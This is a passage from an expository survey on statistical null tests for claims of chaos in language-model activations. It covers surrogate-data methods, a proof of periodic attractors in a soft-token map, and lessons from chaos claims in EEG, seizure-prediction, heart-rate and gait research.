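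The choice of threshold also matters. Jaca and colleagues set it so that a fixed share of pairs, 3 or 5 percent, get a dot, which makes plots comparable but guarantees dots in any data. For 1,000 independent random vectors, a 3 percent rate gives about 15,000 dots above the main diagonal and, by chance, about a dozen diagonal lines of three or more dots. Correlated noise gives more of these lines, because vectors that are close at one step tend to be close at the next. The next step would be to compare the plots with those from matched random data.

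It would help to compare the activation plot with a plot of the text itself that has a dot wherever two tokens are identical. Only diagonals missing from the text plot would then need an explanation other than repeated wording. Researchers could also run the model on a list-filled article written by a person. If the activation plot looks the same as it does for the model's own text, its patterns can't show that the model's own dynamics have an attractor, since the model did not choose the article's words.

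### Periodic orbits with a proof

In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones proved that three periodic orbits of the soft-token map are attractors. The proof uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain the true value and rounds the ends outward. The cosine function shows how such a proof works in one dimension. The cosine of any number between 0.6 and 0.9 lies between 0.62 and 0.83, so the cosine maps this interval into itself. Its slope there is at most 0.79 in absolute value, so any two points in the interval move closer together each time the cosine is applied. The interval therefore contains exactly one fixed point, and every trajectory that starts in the interval approaches it.

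Jones applied a more elaborate version to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with all 24 layers and the full vocabulary. The proof establishes a cycle of eight states at a temperature of about 0.77 and one exact steering strength. It encloses each state in a box that extends $2^{-640}$, or about $10^{-193}$, on either side of its centre in every coordinate. Calculations over the whole boxes show that they contain exactly one such cycle. The first state differs from the states one, two and four steps later, which rules out a shorter cycle.

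The proof of attraction uses the product of the Jacobians over a full cycle. If some power of that product has a norm below 1, every sufficiently small push eventually dies out. Here the norm of the product itself is at most 0.644, and in the long run a small push shrinks to about 1.1 percent of its size per cycle. Looking only at single steps would again have been misleading, since each one stretches some direction by a factor of 1.2 to 21.

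A second proof shows that two attractors coexist at another setting, with a temperature of about 0.71. One is a two-state cycle that produces "is it". The other is a three-state cycle that produces a blank line followed by "The existence". Because the matrices are strongly non-normal, the bounds on the first and second powers of the product were too large to prove attraction. The proof therefore used the eighth powers, which had norms of at most 0.00000002 and 0.0011.

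These orbits fully meet the definition, but the proved basins are tiny. They extend about $10^{-205}$ around a state of the two-state cycle and $10^{-211}$ around one of the three-state cycle, far less than the spacing between ordinary floating-point numbers. We need simulation to estimate which attractor a starting point outside these basins reaches. The proofs also apply only to this model with its fixed prompt, exact temperature and steering, and one averaged embedding as its state, so they do not cover text generation with a growing context.

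They also don't cover the chaotic attractors of the same map, for which the evidence is still numerical. Jones ran 512 trajectories at one strongly chaotic setting; 498 approached the same set, and the other 14 settled on a cycle of four states.

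## Surrogate data and other null tests

Jones could prove that some cycles of the soft-token map are attractors because the map's equations are known. A recording alone allows no such proof, but researchers can compare it with simpler data. They need this comparison because independent random numbers can give a positive exponent and a random walk can give a low dimension. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues turned the comparison into a statistical test in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* (1992) to avoid claims of chaos where correlated noise could explain the data.

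### Ranking a recording among its surrogates

The test has four steps:

1. State a null hypothesis, which is a dull explanation of the recording, such as "these values are correlated noise".
2. Generate surrogates that obey the null hypothesis and match the recording in the properties it allows, such as autocorrelation.
3. Compute the same statistic, with the same settings, on the recording and on every surrogate.
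4. Reject the null hypothesis if the recording's value is more extreme than all the surrogates' values.

Suppose the null hypothesis is true and the analyst has made 19 surrogates. The recording is then one of 20 sequences of the same kind, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of having the lowest value. If the analyst rejects the null only when the recording has the lowest value, the false rejection rate is 5 percent. This one-sided test suits a prediction such as "the dimension will be lower than for noise". A two-sided test rejects the null when the recording has either the lowest or the highest value, so it needs 39 surrogates to keep the rate at 5 percent (2 chances in 40). A one-sided test at 1 percent needs 99.

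An estimator's bias does little harm if it affects the recording and the surrogates equally. For example, the nearest-neighbour method gives a false exponent of about 0.75 for 1,000 independent values, but shuffled copies would give about the same exponent, so the test would usually find no difference. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) therefore advises making each surrogate as long as the recording.

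Some researchers measure a statistic's distance from the surrogates' average in standard deviations instead of ranking it among them. Aggarwal, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Possible fractal nature of accretion flows in MAD and SANE simulations*, study simulated gas flows around black holes using 39 surrogates, the right number for a rank test, but call a series nonlinear if its fractal dimension is at least two standard deviations from the surrogates' average. Schreiber and Schmitz, in *Surrogate time series*, a review of the method, discourage this because it assumes that the statistic follows a normal distribution. A value more than three standard deviations above the average has a probability of 0.13 percent under a normal distribution, but 1.8 percent under an exponential one. However, Prichard and Theiler (1994), in *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously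 measured variables*, found that the two methods agreed well on a brain recording.

### How to make surrogates

The simplest surrogate is a random shuffle of the recorded values. It tests the null hypothesis that the values are independent draws from one distribution. In most recordings, neighbouring values are similar, so we rarely learn anything new by rejecting this hypothesis.

Phase randomization keeps this resemblance. A Fourier transform writes the recording as a sum of waves, each with a frequency, an amplitude and a phase (its starting point within the cycle). The autocorrelation depends only on the amplitudes, so the analyst can change the phases:

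1. Take the Fourier transform of the recording.
2. Add an independent random angle to the phase at each frequency.
3. Transform back.

The null hypothesis here is that the data come from a Gaussian linear process, in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values and normally distributed random shocks. The surrogates are close to normally distributed, which is a problem when the recording is not. In their review, Schreiber and Schmitz show a signal with large bursts that seems to come from a complicated system. They made it by cubing the output of a linear process in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise.

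A broader null hypothesis allows for this kind of distortion. It says that the recording is a Gaussian linear process seen through a fixed function that never reverses the order of two values, such as the cube. Schreiber and Schmitz (1996), in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*, test it with an iterative algorithm:

1. Store the recording's Fourier amplitudes and a sorted list of its values.
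2. Shuffle the recording.
3. Take the Fourier transform of the shuffled series, replace its amplitudes with the stored ones, keep its phases and transform back. This restores the autocorrelation but changes the values.
4. Replace the smallest value with the smallest recorded value, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. This restores the values but slightly changes the autocorrelation.
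5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the series stops changing or the match is close enough.

An older method, from Theiler and colleagues, adjusts the values only once and tends to weaken the autocorrelation. Schreiber and Schmitz tried both methods on 300 series of distorted linear noise, each with 2,048 values. With the older surrogates, a test at the 5 percent level wrongly rejected the null hypothesis 66 percent of the time. With the iterative method, the rate reached the correct 5 percent after about seven rounds.

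*Surrogates with random Fourier Phases* (Räth and Monetti, 2008) used the Lorenz system to show that even the iterative algorithm can leave correlations between the phases, which are supposed to be random. *Test your surrogate data before you test for nonlinearity* gives a sensible precaution in its title. If the recording and its surrogates already differ in a linear statistic, such as the autocorrelation at one step, a difference in a nonlinear statistic may have the same cause.

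For several channels recorded together, Prichard and Theiler add the same random angle to every channel's phase at a given frequency. If two channels have phases of 30 and 80 degrees, adding 200 degrees to both gives 230 and 280, so they are still 50 degrees apart. This preserves the correlations between channels, including delayed ones, because they depend on the phases only through these differences. The null hypothesis is that the data come from a linear Gaussian process with many channels.

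Randomizing each coordinate of the activation vectors separately would be a mistake because it would destroy the correlations between coordinates. The distances between surrogate points would then be nearly equal, as they are for independent random vectors, and the real recording would seem low-dimensional by comparison only because its coordinates vary together.

### Why a test can mislead

These linear null hypotheses assume the process stays the same throughout the recording, so drift or a single unusual event can cause a rejection. Schreiber and Schmitz gave a linear process one large kick at step 1,900, and the test rejected the null hypothesis at the 1 percent level. The surrogates contained many smaller spikes instead of the single large one the kick produced.

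Researchers can allow for some kinds of change by building them into the surrogates. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) describes cutting the recording into steady segments, making surrogates of each one and joining these surrogates together. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (Tan, Walker and colleagues, 2026) explains another approach, which randomizes only the high frequencies and so keeps slow trends. Schreiber and Schmitz took 1,500 daily returns on a German financial instrument and made 19 surrogates that kept the changes in average and variance over 100-day windows. The original series did not stand out from these surrogates.

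A mismatch between the first and last values of a recording can also cause false rejections. The Fourier transform treats the recording as one cycle of an endlessly repeating signal, so the mismatch becomes a sudden jump. Randomizing the phases spreads that jump over the whole surrogate as fine jitter. In an example with 1,500 values, the jump accounted for only 0.45 percent of the signal's total power, yet the surrogates were visibly rougher than the recording. Schreiber and Schmitz solved this by dropping 150 values so that the ends matched. Schreiber's *Constrained randomization of time series data* describes a much slower method that avoids the Fourier transform by rearranging the values until the surrogate has the required properties.

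The way a researcher measures a signal can also make it nonlinear. The iterative surrogates allow for cubing a value but not for squaring it, because −2 and 2 have the same square. In a language model, the length of an activation vector and the distance between successive vectors both involve squares, and normalization divides each coordinate by a number that depends on all the others. A test on any of these quantities could therefore reject the null hypothesis even if the underlying coordinates were linear noise.

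The opposite error, missing a real difference because the test lacks power, is also common. Schreiber and Schmitz compared 1,560 monthly values of the Southern Oscillation Index, a climate measure, with 99 surrogates and could not reject the linear null. Because the equations that govern the climate are nonlinear, they think the most likely explanation is that a single monthly index captures too little of the dynamics.

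Trying many statistics makes false rejections likely. A researcher who tests five statistics at each of 28 layers runs 140 tests, and if every null hypothesis is true, about seven tests will still reject at the 5 percent level. To keep the chance of any false rejection to at most 5 percent, the standard correction divides the level by 140, which requires 2,799 surrogates for each one-sided test. The researcher should also choose the statistic and its settings without looking at the recording under test, because a statistic chosen to suit that recording will suit the surrogates less well.

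### Nonlinear does not mean chaotic

If a recording passes all these checks and still differs from its surrogates, the analyst may conclude that it is not linear noise, or even linear noise that has undergone a simple distortion. This does not show that it is chaotic. For example, a ball that random shocks push back and forth between two valleys moves nonlinearly, but two such balls receiving the same shocks can end up moving together, which means that the exponent is negative. Schreiber and Schmitz complain that many authors have this logic backwards, since chaos implies nonlinearity but not the reverse.

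Rejecting a null hypothesis is more useful when the claim goes no further than the rejection supports. In *Using Information Geometry to Characterize Higher-Order Interactions in EEG*, Albers, Marriott and Tatsuno (2025) looked for interactions among three brain signals that pairwise relations could not explain. Their phase-randomized surrogates kept each signal's frequencies but removed such interactions, so comparing the real signals with the surrogates tested the claim directly.

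Phase randomization is the wrong null for other claims. Some neuroscientists measure how much a recording's statistics change when they play it backwards. A Gaussian linear process with one channel has the same statistics in both directions, but one with two channels may not. For example, the second channel might repeat the first channel a step later, and reversing the recording would make the second channel lead. Adding the same random phases to both channels preserves the delay, so the surrogates are asymmetric too.

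Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Kringelbach and colleagues (2025), in *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics*, report that Lynn and colleagues compared several kinds of surrogates. Shuffling the time points removed the asymmetry, except for a small noise floor that comes from having too little data. Phase randomization did not remove it, whether they applied it to channels separately or together. Shuffling is therefore the right null for testing whether a recording has any asymmetry. Multichannel phase randomization would suit the narrower claim that the recording has more asymmetry than linear delays can explain.

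### Testing one answer of 1,000 tokens

A token-wise trajectory of 1,000 vectors with 1,536 coordinates each is about the size of the recordings that Jaca and colleagues analysed. The multichannel surrogate is the obvious choice for such a trajectory, but it has surprisingly few free parameters. A series of 1,000 values has 499 frequencies whose phases can vary, excluding the constant part and the highest frequency, and these 499 angles determine all 1,536,000 numbers in a surrogate.

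Adding the same angles to every channel is equivalent to replacing each vector with a mixture of all the recorded vectors:

$$\tilde{x}_t = \sum_{s=0}^{999} c_s\, x_{t-s}$$

The weights $c_s$ depend only on the 499 angles, and the count wraps around from the first token to the last. If the similarity between two recorded vectors depended only on how many tokens apart they were, the mixing would preserve every distance exactly, and therefore also the correlation dimension and the recurrence plot. Smooth noise with many independent coordinates comes close to this case.

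Text returns to earlier wording and topics at particular places. The mixing used to make the surrogates smears out these returns, so the recording will probably differ from its surrogates. A trajectory on a chaotic attractor also returns close to earlier states at particular times, so the test could reject the null hypothesis either for a chaotic system or for a list in which every item begins with the same phrase.

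Fitting a linear process instead has a different problem, which is that the recording has fewer vectors (1,000) than dimensions (1,536). After subtracting the average, the vectors span at most 999 directions, so their covariance matrix has no variance in at least 537. A linear rule from one vector to the next has about 2.4 million coefficients, but the recording contains only 999 transitions. If the vectors are linearly independent, some linear rule reproduces every transition exactly, without noise. Such a rule exists however the model produced the text, so nobody can show from this recording alone that the dynamics in the full space are nonlinear.

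A workable test has to use fewer dimensions and more texts. One possible design, for the claim that a dimension estimate is lower than linear noise would give, is as follows:

1. Use a separate set of answers to choose ten principal components, the range of distances for the fit and the number of neighbouring tokens to ignore. A linear rule in ten dimensions has only 100 coefficients, and 999 transitions provide 9,990 numbers to fit them to.
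2. In each test answer, leave out the opening tokens and find a long stretch with matching ends in all ten components and a steady average and variance.
3. Make 99 surrogates with the multichannel version of the iterative algorithm, and check that their autocorrelations and cross-correlations match the recording's. Paluš (1995), in *Detecting nonlinearity in multivariate time series*, pairs his nonlinear statistic with a linear one for this purpose.
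4. Count a rejection if the recording's dimension is among the lowest five of the 100 values.
5. Repeat this for 40 unrelated prompts. If the null hypothesis is true, about two will give a rejection by chance. Five or more would do so in 4.8 percent of such experiments.

If step 2 finds no steady stretch, the linear null is already false, and rejecting it would add no information. This may happen often, since a long answer restates the problem, works through it, and then concludes. A researcher could still use nulls that don't assume a steady process.

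### Nulls that suit a language model

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem with recordings of many neurons. In 2017, some of them introduced a way to generate surrogate data that keeps the recordings' covariance across time, neurons and experimental conditions but is otherwise as random as possible. Comparing the recordings with this data tests whether a pattern in the whole population is an expected by-product of those covariances. For a language model, the test would use activation coordinates in place of neurons and prompts in place of conditions.

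This null preserves the similarity between particular moments, such as tokens 12 and 480, so it does not require the data to be stationary. It would also suit the layer-wise data of Fernando and Guitchounts. If the surrogate data traced equally smooth curves through the layers, attractors would not be needed to explain those curves.

| Null | What it keeps | What else could explain a difference |
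|---|---|---|
| Recorded vectors in random order | The set of vectors and all the distances between them | Any resemblance between neighbouring tokens |
| Same random phases in every channel | Autocorrelations and delayed correlations between channels | Changes of topic, repeated phrases |
| Fitted linear process | The linear relations that the fit captures | A poor fit, changes of topic |
| Matched covariance across tokens and units | Which tokens are alike and which units vary together | One unit following another with a delay |
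| Random weights, same text | The architecture and the wording | Anything the model learned, related to reasoning or not |
| Same model, other text of equal length | The trained weights | Differences in wording, repetition or difficulty |

The first four nulls are about the recording, and the last two are about the model. The last one matters most for a claim about reasoning. For example, a researcher could compute the statistic while the model solves a problem, and again while it copies the same solution from the prompt. The wording would be identical, so a difference in the statistic could not come from vocabulary or repetition. But copying differs from solving in other ways, such as how confidently the model predicts each token, so this comparison would need a second control.

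When surrogates come from a fitted process, the analyst chooses the coefficients that best suit the recording, so the recording is unusually typical of the model's output. Schreiber and Schmitz warn that this biases the test against rejecting the null hypothesis.

A researcher comparing a trained network with an untrained one should run both on the same text, because a network with random weights generates gibberish. Training also changes the magnitude of the weights, which can change an exponent even if the network has learned nothing specific. Shuffling the entries within each trained weight matrix gives a second baseline whose weights have the same magnitudes as the trained network's.

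### What random weights revealed about sparse autoencoders

Tests on models with random weights have already changed how researchers interpret results from sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability method. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to express each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. To check whether the features make sense, researchers often ask a language model to describe each one from example texts, then score how well the description predicts where the feature is active in new texts. High scores seem to be evidence that the autoencoder has found concepts used by the model being studied.

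In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found interpretability scores broadly similar to those for trained transformers. A random network has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on which words it receives. A feature that is active only on the word "river" is easy to describe, whether or not the network uses it. A high average score is therefore not evidence that a model has learned concepts, although the features in trained models may still be meaningful.

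Trajectory statistics carry the same risk, because a network with random weights also maps similar words to similar vectors. Untrained Pythia models, for example, have positive layer exponents. A random network given a list with a repeated template may also produce the diagonals and grids that Jaca and colleagues saw in their recurrence plots.

### Comparisons in the studies of 2025 and 2026

Several of the recent studies include some kind of null comparison, but they vary in how well it fits the claim.

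| Study | Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Jaca and colleagues | Independent random vectors | Last-layer vectors are not independent noise |
| Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) | Layers in random order | The order of the layers matters |
| Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) | Random weights | Training narrows the directions that the network amplifies |
| Farid | Random weights and saved copies from training | Training increases the sensitivity of single layers |
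| Blayney and colleagues | Random weights | Re-reading the input makes most versions of a loop settle, even without training |
| Jones | A random vector in place of the prompt | The loop can be chaotic without a meaningful prompt |
| Du and Tanaka-Ishii | Texts with shuffled words | The dimension depends on word order |

None of these comparisons matches the recording's autocorrelation, so none tests against correlated noise. Most of the studies don't need such a test. Farid and Blayney et al. both ask what training or architecture contributes, which a comparison with random weights tests directly. Jones works with a known map, so the exponent doesn't have to be inferred from a recording.

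The gap matters most for Jaca and colleagues, who infer low-dimensional chaos from recorded activations. They test against a null of independent vectors, which is the easiest to reject. Li and colleagues have no untrained baseline for their claim about deep layers. Neither missing comparison would need new theory or much computing. Li and colleagues could repeat their measurement on the same architecture with random weights. Jaca and colleagues could run their existing analysis on activations from other texts of equal length, including some written by people.

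## How chaos claims fared in brain, heart and gait recordings

Physiologists began reporting chaos in recordings of the brain and heart in the 1980s. The recordings were short and noisy, and they took a decade or more to run suitable null tests. Few of the chaos claims survived. One of the statistics is still used for a more modest purpose, measuring how steadily people walk.

### Low-dimensional chaos in the brain

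An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull. In *Low-dimensional chaos in an instance of epilepsy*, Babloyantz and Destexhe (1986) analysed the EEG of a single epileptic seizure. They estimated a correlation dimension of 2.05, compared with 4.05 for deep sleep, and concluded that the seizure had a chaotic attractor. In *Chaotic time series analyses of epileptic seizures*, Frank, Lookman and colleagues (1990) tested several seizures and found evidence of chaos in two. They relied on a Lyapunov exponent because they thought a dimension alone could not show whether a seizure was chaotic.

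In *On the Evidence for Low-Dimensional Chaos in an Epileptic Electroencephalogram* (1995), Theiler analyzed a seizure recording from a data set that partly overlapped with theirs. The signal was a nearly regular train of cycles, each with a sharp spike and a slow wave. Phase-randomized surrogates are a poor null for such a signal because randomizing the phases destroys the spikes. A test against them would reject the null for almost any train of spikes, even if the small differences between cycles were due to chance.

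Theiler therefore cut the recording into cycles and shuffled them. These surrogates keep the shape of the spikes but lose any rule by which one cycle determines the next. A chaotic system would have such a rule. According to *Nonlinear dynamics of epileptic seizures on basis of intracranial EEG recordings* (Pijn, Velis and colleagues, 1997), Theiler found no clearly low dimension, and the recording hardly differed from the randomized signals.

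The claims about healthy brains fared no better. In *Re-examination of the evidence for low-dimensional, nonlinear structure in the human electroencephalogram*, Theiler and Rapp (1996) reanalysed recordings that had seemed low-dimensional. An early stage of this work compared 220 signals from people resting or doing mental arithmetic with 39 surrogates per signal. The original equipment had sampled the voltage much faster than it changed, so most of the close pairs of points came from neighbouring moments. With a method less sensitive to such pairs, the recordings looked like filtered noise. The dimension was also poor at distinguishing rest from mental work, so it was not a useful practical index either.

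Brain activity may still be nonlinear. Paluš found a nonlinear component in recordings from five healthy volunteers, but it was inconsistent with low-dimensional chaos. Pijn and colleagues used electrodes inside the skull and found that seizures often begin as a low-dimensional oscillation near their source. Chaos isn't needed to explain this, since a perfectly regular oscillation has a dimension of 1.

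Pijn and colleagues guarded against the effects of correlation between neighbouring moments by comparing their recordings with surrogates and ignoring pairs of points less than 150 milliseconds apart. When slow voltage changes made that window too short, the dimension came out falsely low, so they filtered those changes out. They acknowledged that, strictly speaking, a correlation dimension doesn't apply to the start of a seizure, because the brain's behaviour is changing. They used it anyway to follow a seizure's spread, and the results agreed closely with what experts saw in the traces. This agreement supports using the dimension to describe the signal, but it doesn't show how much the dimension adds to the experts' reading.

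### Exponents that fall before a seizure

Many people with epilepsy would benefit from even a few minutes' warning, so researchers looked for signs of an approaching seizure. The best-known work with Lyapunov exponents began with one patient. *Phase Space Topography and the Lyapunov Exponent of Electrocorticograms in Partial Seizures* (Iasemidis, Sackellares and colleagues, 1990) analysed three of the patient's seizures, recorded with 16 electrodes on the surface of the brain. It applied a modified version of Wolf's algorithm to 12-second segments, with seven values per state.

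The estimated exponent dropped at the start of each seizure, first at the electrodes nearest to where the seizure began. At one electrode it fell from 7.56 bits per second shortly before a seizure to 0.98 during it (about 5.2 and 0.7 in natural-log units). Iasemidis and colleagues took the positive values as evidence of a chaotic attractor. Selecting close neighbours can also produce positive values in noise, so the drop was the more interesting finding.

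The segments also held less information than their length suggests. Each contained 6,000 values, but the researchers had filtered out frequencies above 50 hertz. About 100 values per second are enough to describe such a signal, so each segment had roughly 1,200 independent values. Under Eckmann and Ruelle's rule, that is enough to estimate exponents for an attractor of up to about three dimensions.

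A drop at the start of a seizure can help detect it, but a warning has to come earlier, so the group looked for a period before the seizure when the exponents at different electrodes became more alike. In 2001 it reported predicting 91 percent of 58 seizures in five patients, an average of 49 minutes ahead. However, the evaluation included no separate seizure-free recordings for calculating a false alarm rate.

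Lai and colleagues challenged the approach in *Inability of Lyapunov exponents to predict epileptic seizures* (2003). They used a standard chaotic system to show that noise and the random scatter of short-window estimates can hide a real change in the exponent. They also presented a recording from one patient, which can't show that the method fails for everyone, but noise and scatter are general problems. Iasemidis, Tsakalis and colleagues published a comment on the paper in 2005, and Lai and colleagues replied. In *Comparison between STLmax and PSD in ECoG Analysis* (2006), Frei, Osorio and colleagues, including Lai, added that these short-term exponents are very sensitive to the analyst's settings and hard to interpret.

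### Alarms at random times

The more useful test was to compare the predictions with chance. In 2005, the group behind the method reported that a warning system tested in ten patients predicted 68.75 percent of seizures in the test data, with 0.15 false alarms per hour. An alarm counts as correct if a seizure follows within a set period, called the prediction horizon, so even random alarms will often be correct if the horizon is long enough.

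If alarms come at random at an average rate of $F$ per hour and the horizon is $T$ hours, the chance that at least one alarm falls within the horizon before a given seizure is $1 - e^{-FT}$. At 0.15 alarms per hour, this gives:

| Prediction horizon | Seizures "predicted" by random alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14% |
| 3 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 70% |

The number of seizures matters too. If a patient has four seizures and the horizon is three hours, random alarms would predict at least three of them about 14 percent of the time, so a 75 percent success rate would be weak evidence.

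Winterhalder, Schelter and colleagues (2006) compared the system with a random predictor for each patient, using the horizon, false-alarm rate and number of seizures from the original study. The system beat the random predictor in five of the ten patients on the training data, but in only two on the test data. If each comparison had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, two or more successes in ten would occur by luck about 9 percent of the time. Winterhalder and colleagues also calculated that 68 percent of the alarms on the test data were false. Chaovalitwongse, Iasemidis and colleagues (2006) published a reply.

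A random predictor is easy to calculate, but it assumes that alarms are independent of each other and of the time of day. Andrzejak, Kreuz and colleagues (2003), in *Testing the null hypothesis of the nonexistence of a preseizure state*, proposed a more flexible test called seizure-time surrogates. They noted that none of the earlier prediction studies had tested its performance against a null hypothesis. The test works as follows:

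1. Compute the statistic along the whole recording and leave it unchanged.
2. Replace the real seizure times with artificial ones, for example by putting the intervals between seizures in random order.
3. Measure how well the statistic separates the periods before these artificial seizures from the rest of the recording.
4. Repeat this many times and check whether the real seizure times give a better result.

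Ordinary surrogates test whether a signal is more than linear noise, while seizure-time surrogates test whether the statistic is related to seizures. A bias in the exponent does little harm to either test.

*On the Predictability of Seizures* (Mormann, Kreuz and colleagues, 2003) applied the test to more than 300 hours of recordings from five patients. Contrary to earlier reports, statistics computed from a single electrode did no better than chance. Statistics that compared two electrodes, such as how closely their signals were synchronized, did significantly better.

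The larger analysis in *On the predictability of epileptic seizures* (2005) compared 30 statistics, again in five patients. Single-electrode statistics reached significance only when the researchers evaluated each electrode and seizure separately and used a baseline that adapted over time. Linear statistics performed as well as nonlinear ones or better, so finding any warning signal did not require chaos theory.

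*Seizure prediction* (2018), by Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues, reports that an influential 2007 review concluded that the evidence did not show whether anyone could predict seizures. It also reports that no entrant beat chance in two contests, held in 2007 and 2009. In a later trial it describes, an implanted device ran a separate algorithm for each person. Eleven people completed the setup phase, and nine of them had enough seizures for the researchers to develop an algorithm. The device beat chance in all nine during the test phase.

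The device worked very well in three of the participants, but they had few seizures during the four months of testing. For one person, it predicted all three seizures while showing a high-risk warning 31 percent of the time. A warning that was on at random 31 percent of the time would have a 3 percent chance of catching all three. For another person, it also predicted all three seizures, but the warning was on only 3 percent of the time, which is far more convincing.

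*Seizure forecasting* (Karoly, Stirling and colleagues, 2026) reports that seizure risk follows biological rhythms and patterns specific to each patient. Forecasts have done well on many existing data sets, but prospective tests in daily life are still rare. The rhythms also affect the choice of null. If someone's seizures usually happen at night, any statistic that changes during sleep will predict them better than alarms at random times, so the artificial seizures used in the null should also happen mostly at night.

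The same test would work for a claim that instability in a language model precedes a reasoning error. A researcher could keep the measured growth rates and move the positions marked as errors. Errors might be more common late in an answer, where the growth rate could differ for other reasons. To control for this, the researcher could swap error positions between answers of similar length.

### Is the normal heart rate chaotic?

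The time between heartbeats varies even in a healthy person at rest. *Decrease of cardiac chaos in congestive heart failure* (Poon and Merrill, 1997) argued that this variation is chaotic and that heart failure makes it less so. In 2001, Poon and Barahona proposed a test for chaos in noisy data called noise titration. The analyst fits a linear and a nonlinear model to predict the next value. If the nonlinear model predicts better, the analyst adds random noise to the data until that advantage disappears. The amount of noise needed is called the "noise limit", and Poon and Barahona interpreted a positive noise limit as a sign of chaos.

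In 2009 the journal *Chaos* invited researchers to debate whether the normal heart rate is chaotic. It offered them recordings from 15 people: five healthy, five with heart failure and five with atrial fibrillation, a disorder that makes the heartbeat irregular. Baillie, Cecen and Erkal concluded that normal heartbeats are nonlinear but not chaotic.

Zhang, Holden and colleagues simulated the pacemaker cells of a rabbit's heart and made the level of acetylcholine, a chemical that slows the heart, fluctuate at random. Both the estimated Lyapunov exponent and the noise limit from noise titration indicated chaos, although the irregularity came from the random input. In a separate paper the same year, Freitas, Letellier and Aguirre showed that noise titration can also mistake coloured noise for chaos.

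Wessel, Riedl and Kurths argued that nobody could determine whether the heart is chaotic without studying what drives it. In one example, the effects of breathing on heart rate and blood pressure explained 96 percent of the variation. They also completely separated three groups of recordings by combining linear and nonlinear statistics. A doctor could therefore use such statistics without knowing whether the heart is chaotic.

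Wu, Poon and colleagues still argued that heart rate is chaotic in *Chaotic signatures of heart rate variability and its power spectrum in health, aging and heart failure* (2009). They used noise titration and reported chaos that varied over the day and was linked to breathing. But irregular breathing can make the heart rate irregular even if the heart's own dynamics are not chaotic. Schreiber's analysis of healthy heartbeats also gives the claim little support, because it yielded no usable exponent.

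When a language model samples tokens, the random draws act much like the fluctuating acetylcholine in the simulation, so they could be the source of a positive exponent estimated from the recording.

### Walking stability without chaos

Researchers who study walking use similar estimators but usually make no claim about chaos. They record acceleration over many strides with a sensor on the trunk, then usually apply Rosenstein's algorithm, treating similar moments in different strides as close neighbours. The slope over the first step or stride is the short-term divergence exponent, and a second slope, often taken between the fourth and tenth strides, is the long-term exponent. Researchers interpret a higher exponent as a less stable walk because it means that small differences between strides grow faster.

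Neither number is a true Lyapunov exponent, because the curve bends and some of the growth comes from noise, as each stride meets its own small disturbances. Researchers have therefore tested whether the numbers are repeatable and useful under fixed conditions.

In *Statistical precision and sensitivity of measures of dynamic gait stability*, Bruijn and colleagues (2009) estimated two Lyapunov exponents from recordings of nine healthy people walking on a treadmill. Both exponents changed with the number of strides analyzed, so comparisons are fair only when that number is the same. Longer recordings gave more precise estimates. Both exponents responded to a change in walking speed, but detecting the smaller effect of a mental task during walking took more than 150 strides.

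Reynard and Terrier (2014), in *Local dynamic stability of treadmill walking*, measured 95 people in two sessions nine days apart. They calculated the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if repeated measurements of each person agree perfectly and near 0 if they agree no better than measurements of different people. Within one session, they found:

| Part of the curve | 35 strides | 70 strides |
|---|---|---|
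| First step or first stride | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Strides 4 to 10 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

The correlation between the two sessions was only about 0.60, even with 210 strides per session. Recording more strides on one day doesn't remove a person's day-to-day variation, so Reynard and Terrier recommended averaging measurements from several days.

The choice of algorithm also affects the results. In *Sensitivity of the Wolf's and Rosenstein's algorithms to evaluate local dynamic stability from small gait data sets*, Cignetti, Decker and Stergiou (2012) found that Rosenstein's algorithm came closer to the true exponent on short recordings of the Lorenz system. But Wolf's algorithm was better at detecting a difference between young and older adults walking, and they recommended it for small gait data sets. Values from the two algorithms are not interchangeable.

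The main practical question is whether the index can identify people who are likely to fall. Toebes and colleagues (2012) tested 134 people aged 50 to 75 and found that higher short-term exponents were associated with falls in the previous year. Greater variability from stride to stride, which is much simpler to calculate, was also associated with those falls. This doesn't show that the exponent predicts falls, because a fall can change how someone walks.

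*Assessing the stability of human locomotion* (Bruijn and colleagues, 2013) reviewed evidence from theory, simple walking models, experiments and studies of falls. It found the strongest support for the short-term exponent and measures of variability. The long-term exponent did badly in the models, experiments and studies of falls, although it covers more strides and so seems closer to the definition of a Lyapunov exponent. These comparisons justified using the short-term exponent, and a biased estimator was good enough because researchers kept the procedure the same.

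A divergence rate for language models could become a similar index. Researchers would have to fix the perturbation size, number of tokens, distance measure and numerical precision, then check that a model's value is repeatable across sets of prompts. They would also have to compare the rate with simpler statistics, such as how often the top two tokens are nearly tied.

### Advantages of recording a model

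Recordings of language models avoid several of the problems that physiologists faced. Activations have no sensor noise, only rounding error, which researchers can reduce with more precise arithmetic. Researchers can also save the full context and every cached vector, whereas Iasemidis and colleagues had 16 voltages from a whole brain. Physiologists could not hold a patient's breathing and nerve signals fixed, but researchers can easily restart a model from the same state with the same input, and fixing the random draws removes one possible source of irregularity.

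Interventions are just as easy. Gait researchers wait for two strides to be similar by chance because repeatedly pushing an elderly patient would be dangerous. With a model, researchers could push thousands of copies of the same state in chosen directions and measure each response directly. This would avoid the bias that comes from searching a recording for close neighbours.

Failures are also far easier to collect than seizures. A researcher can gather thousands of wrong answers on new questions, while two of the best results in the implant trial rested on three seizures each. But so much data also makes it easy to try hundreds of statistics and report one that works by chance. The seizure-prediction contests of 2014 and 2016 drew more than 1,200 participants, and Kuhlmann and colleagues warn that with so many algorithms, some could do well by luck.

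## From a sound statistic to an explanation of the model

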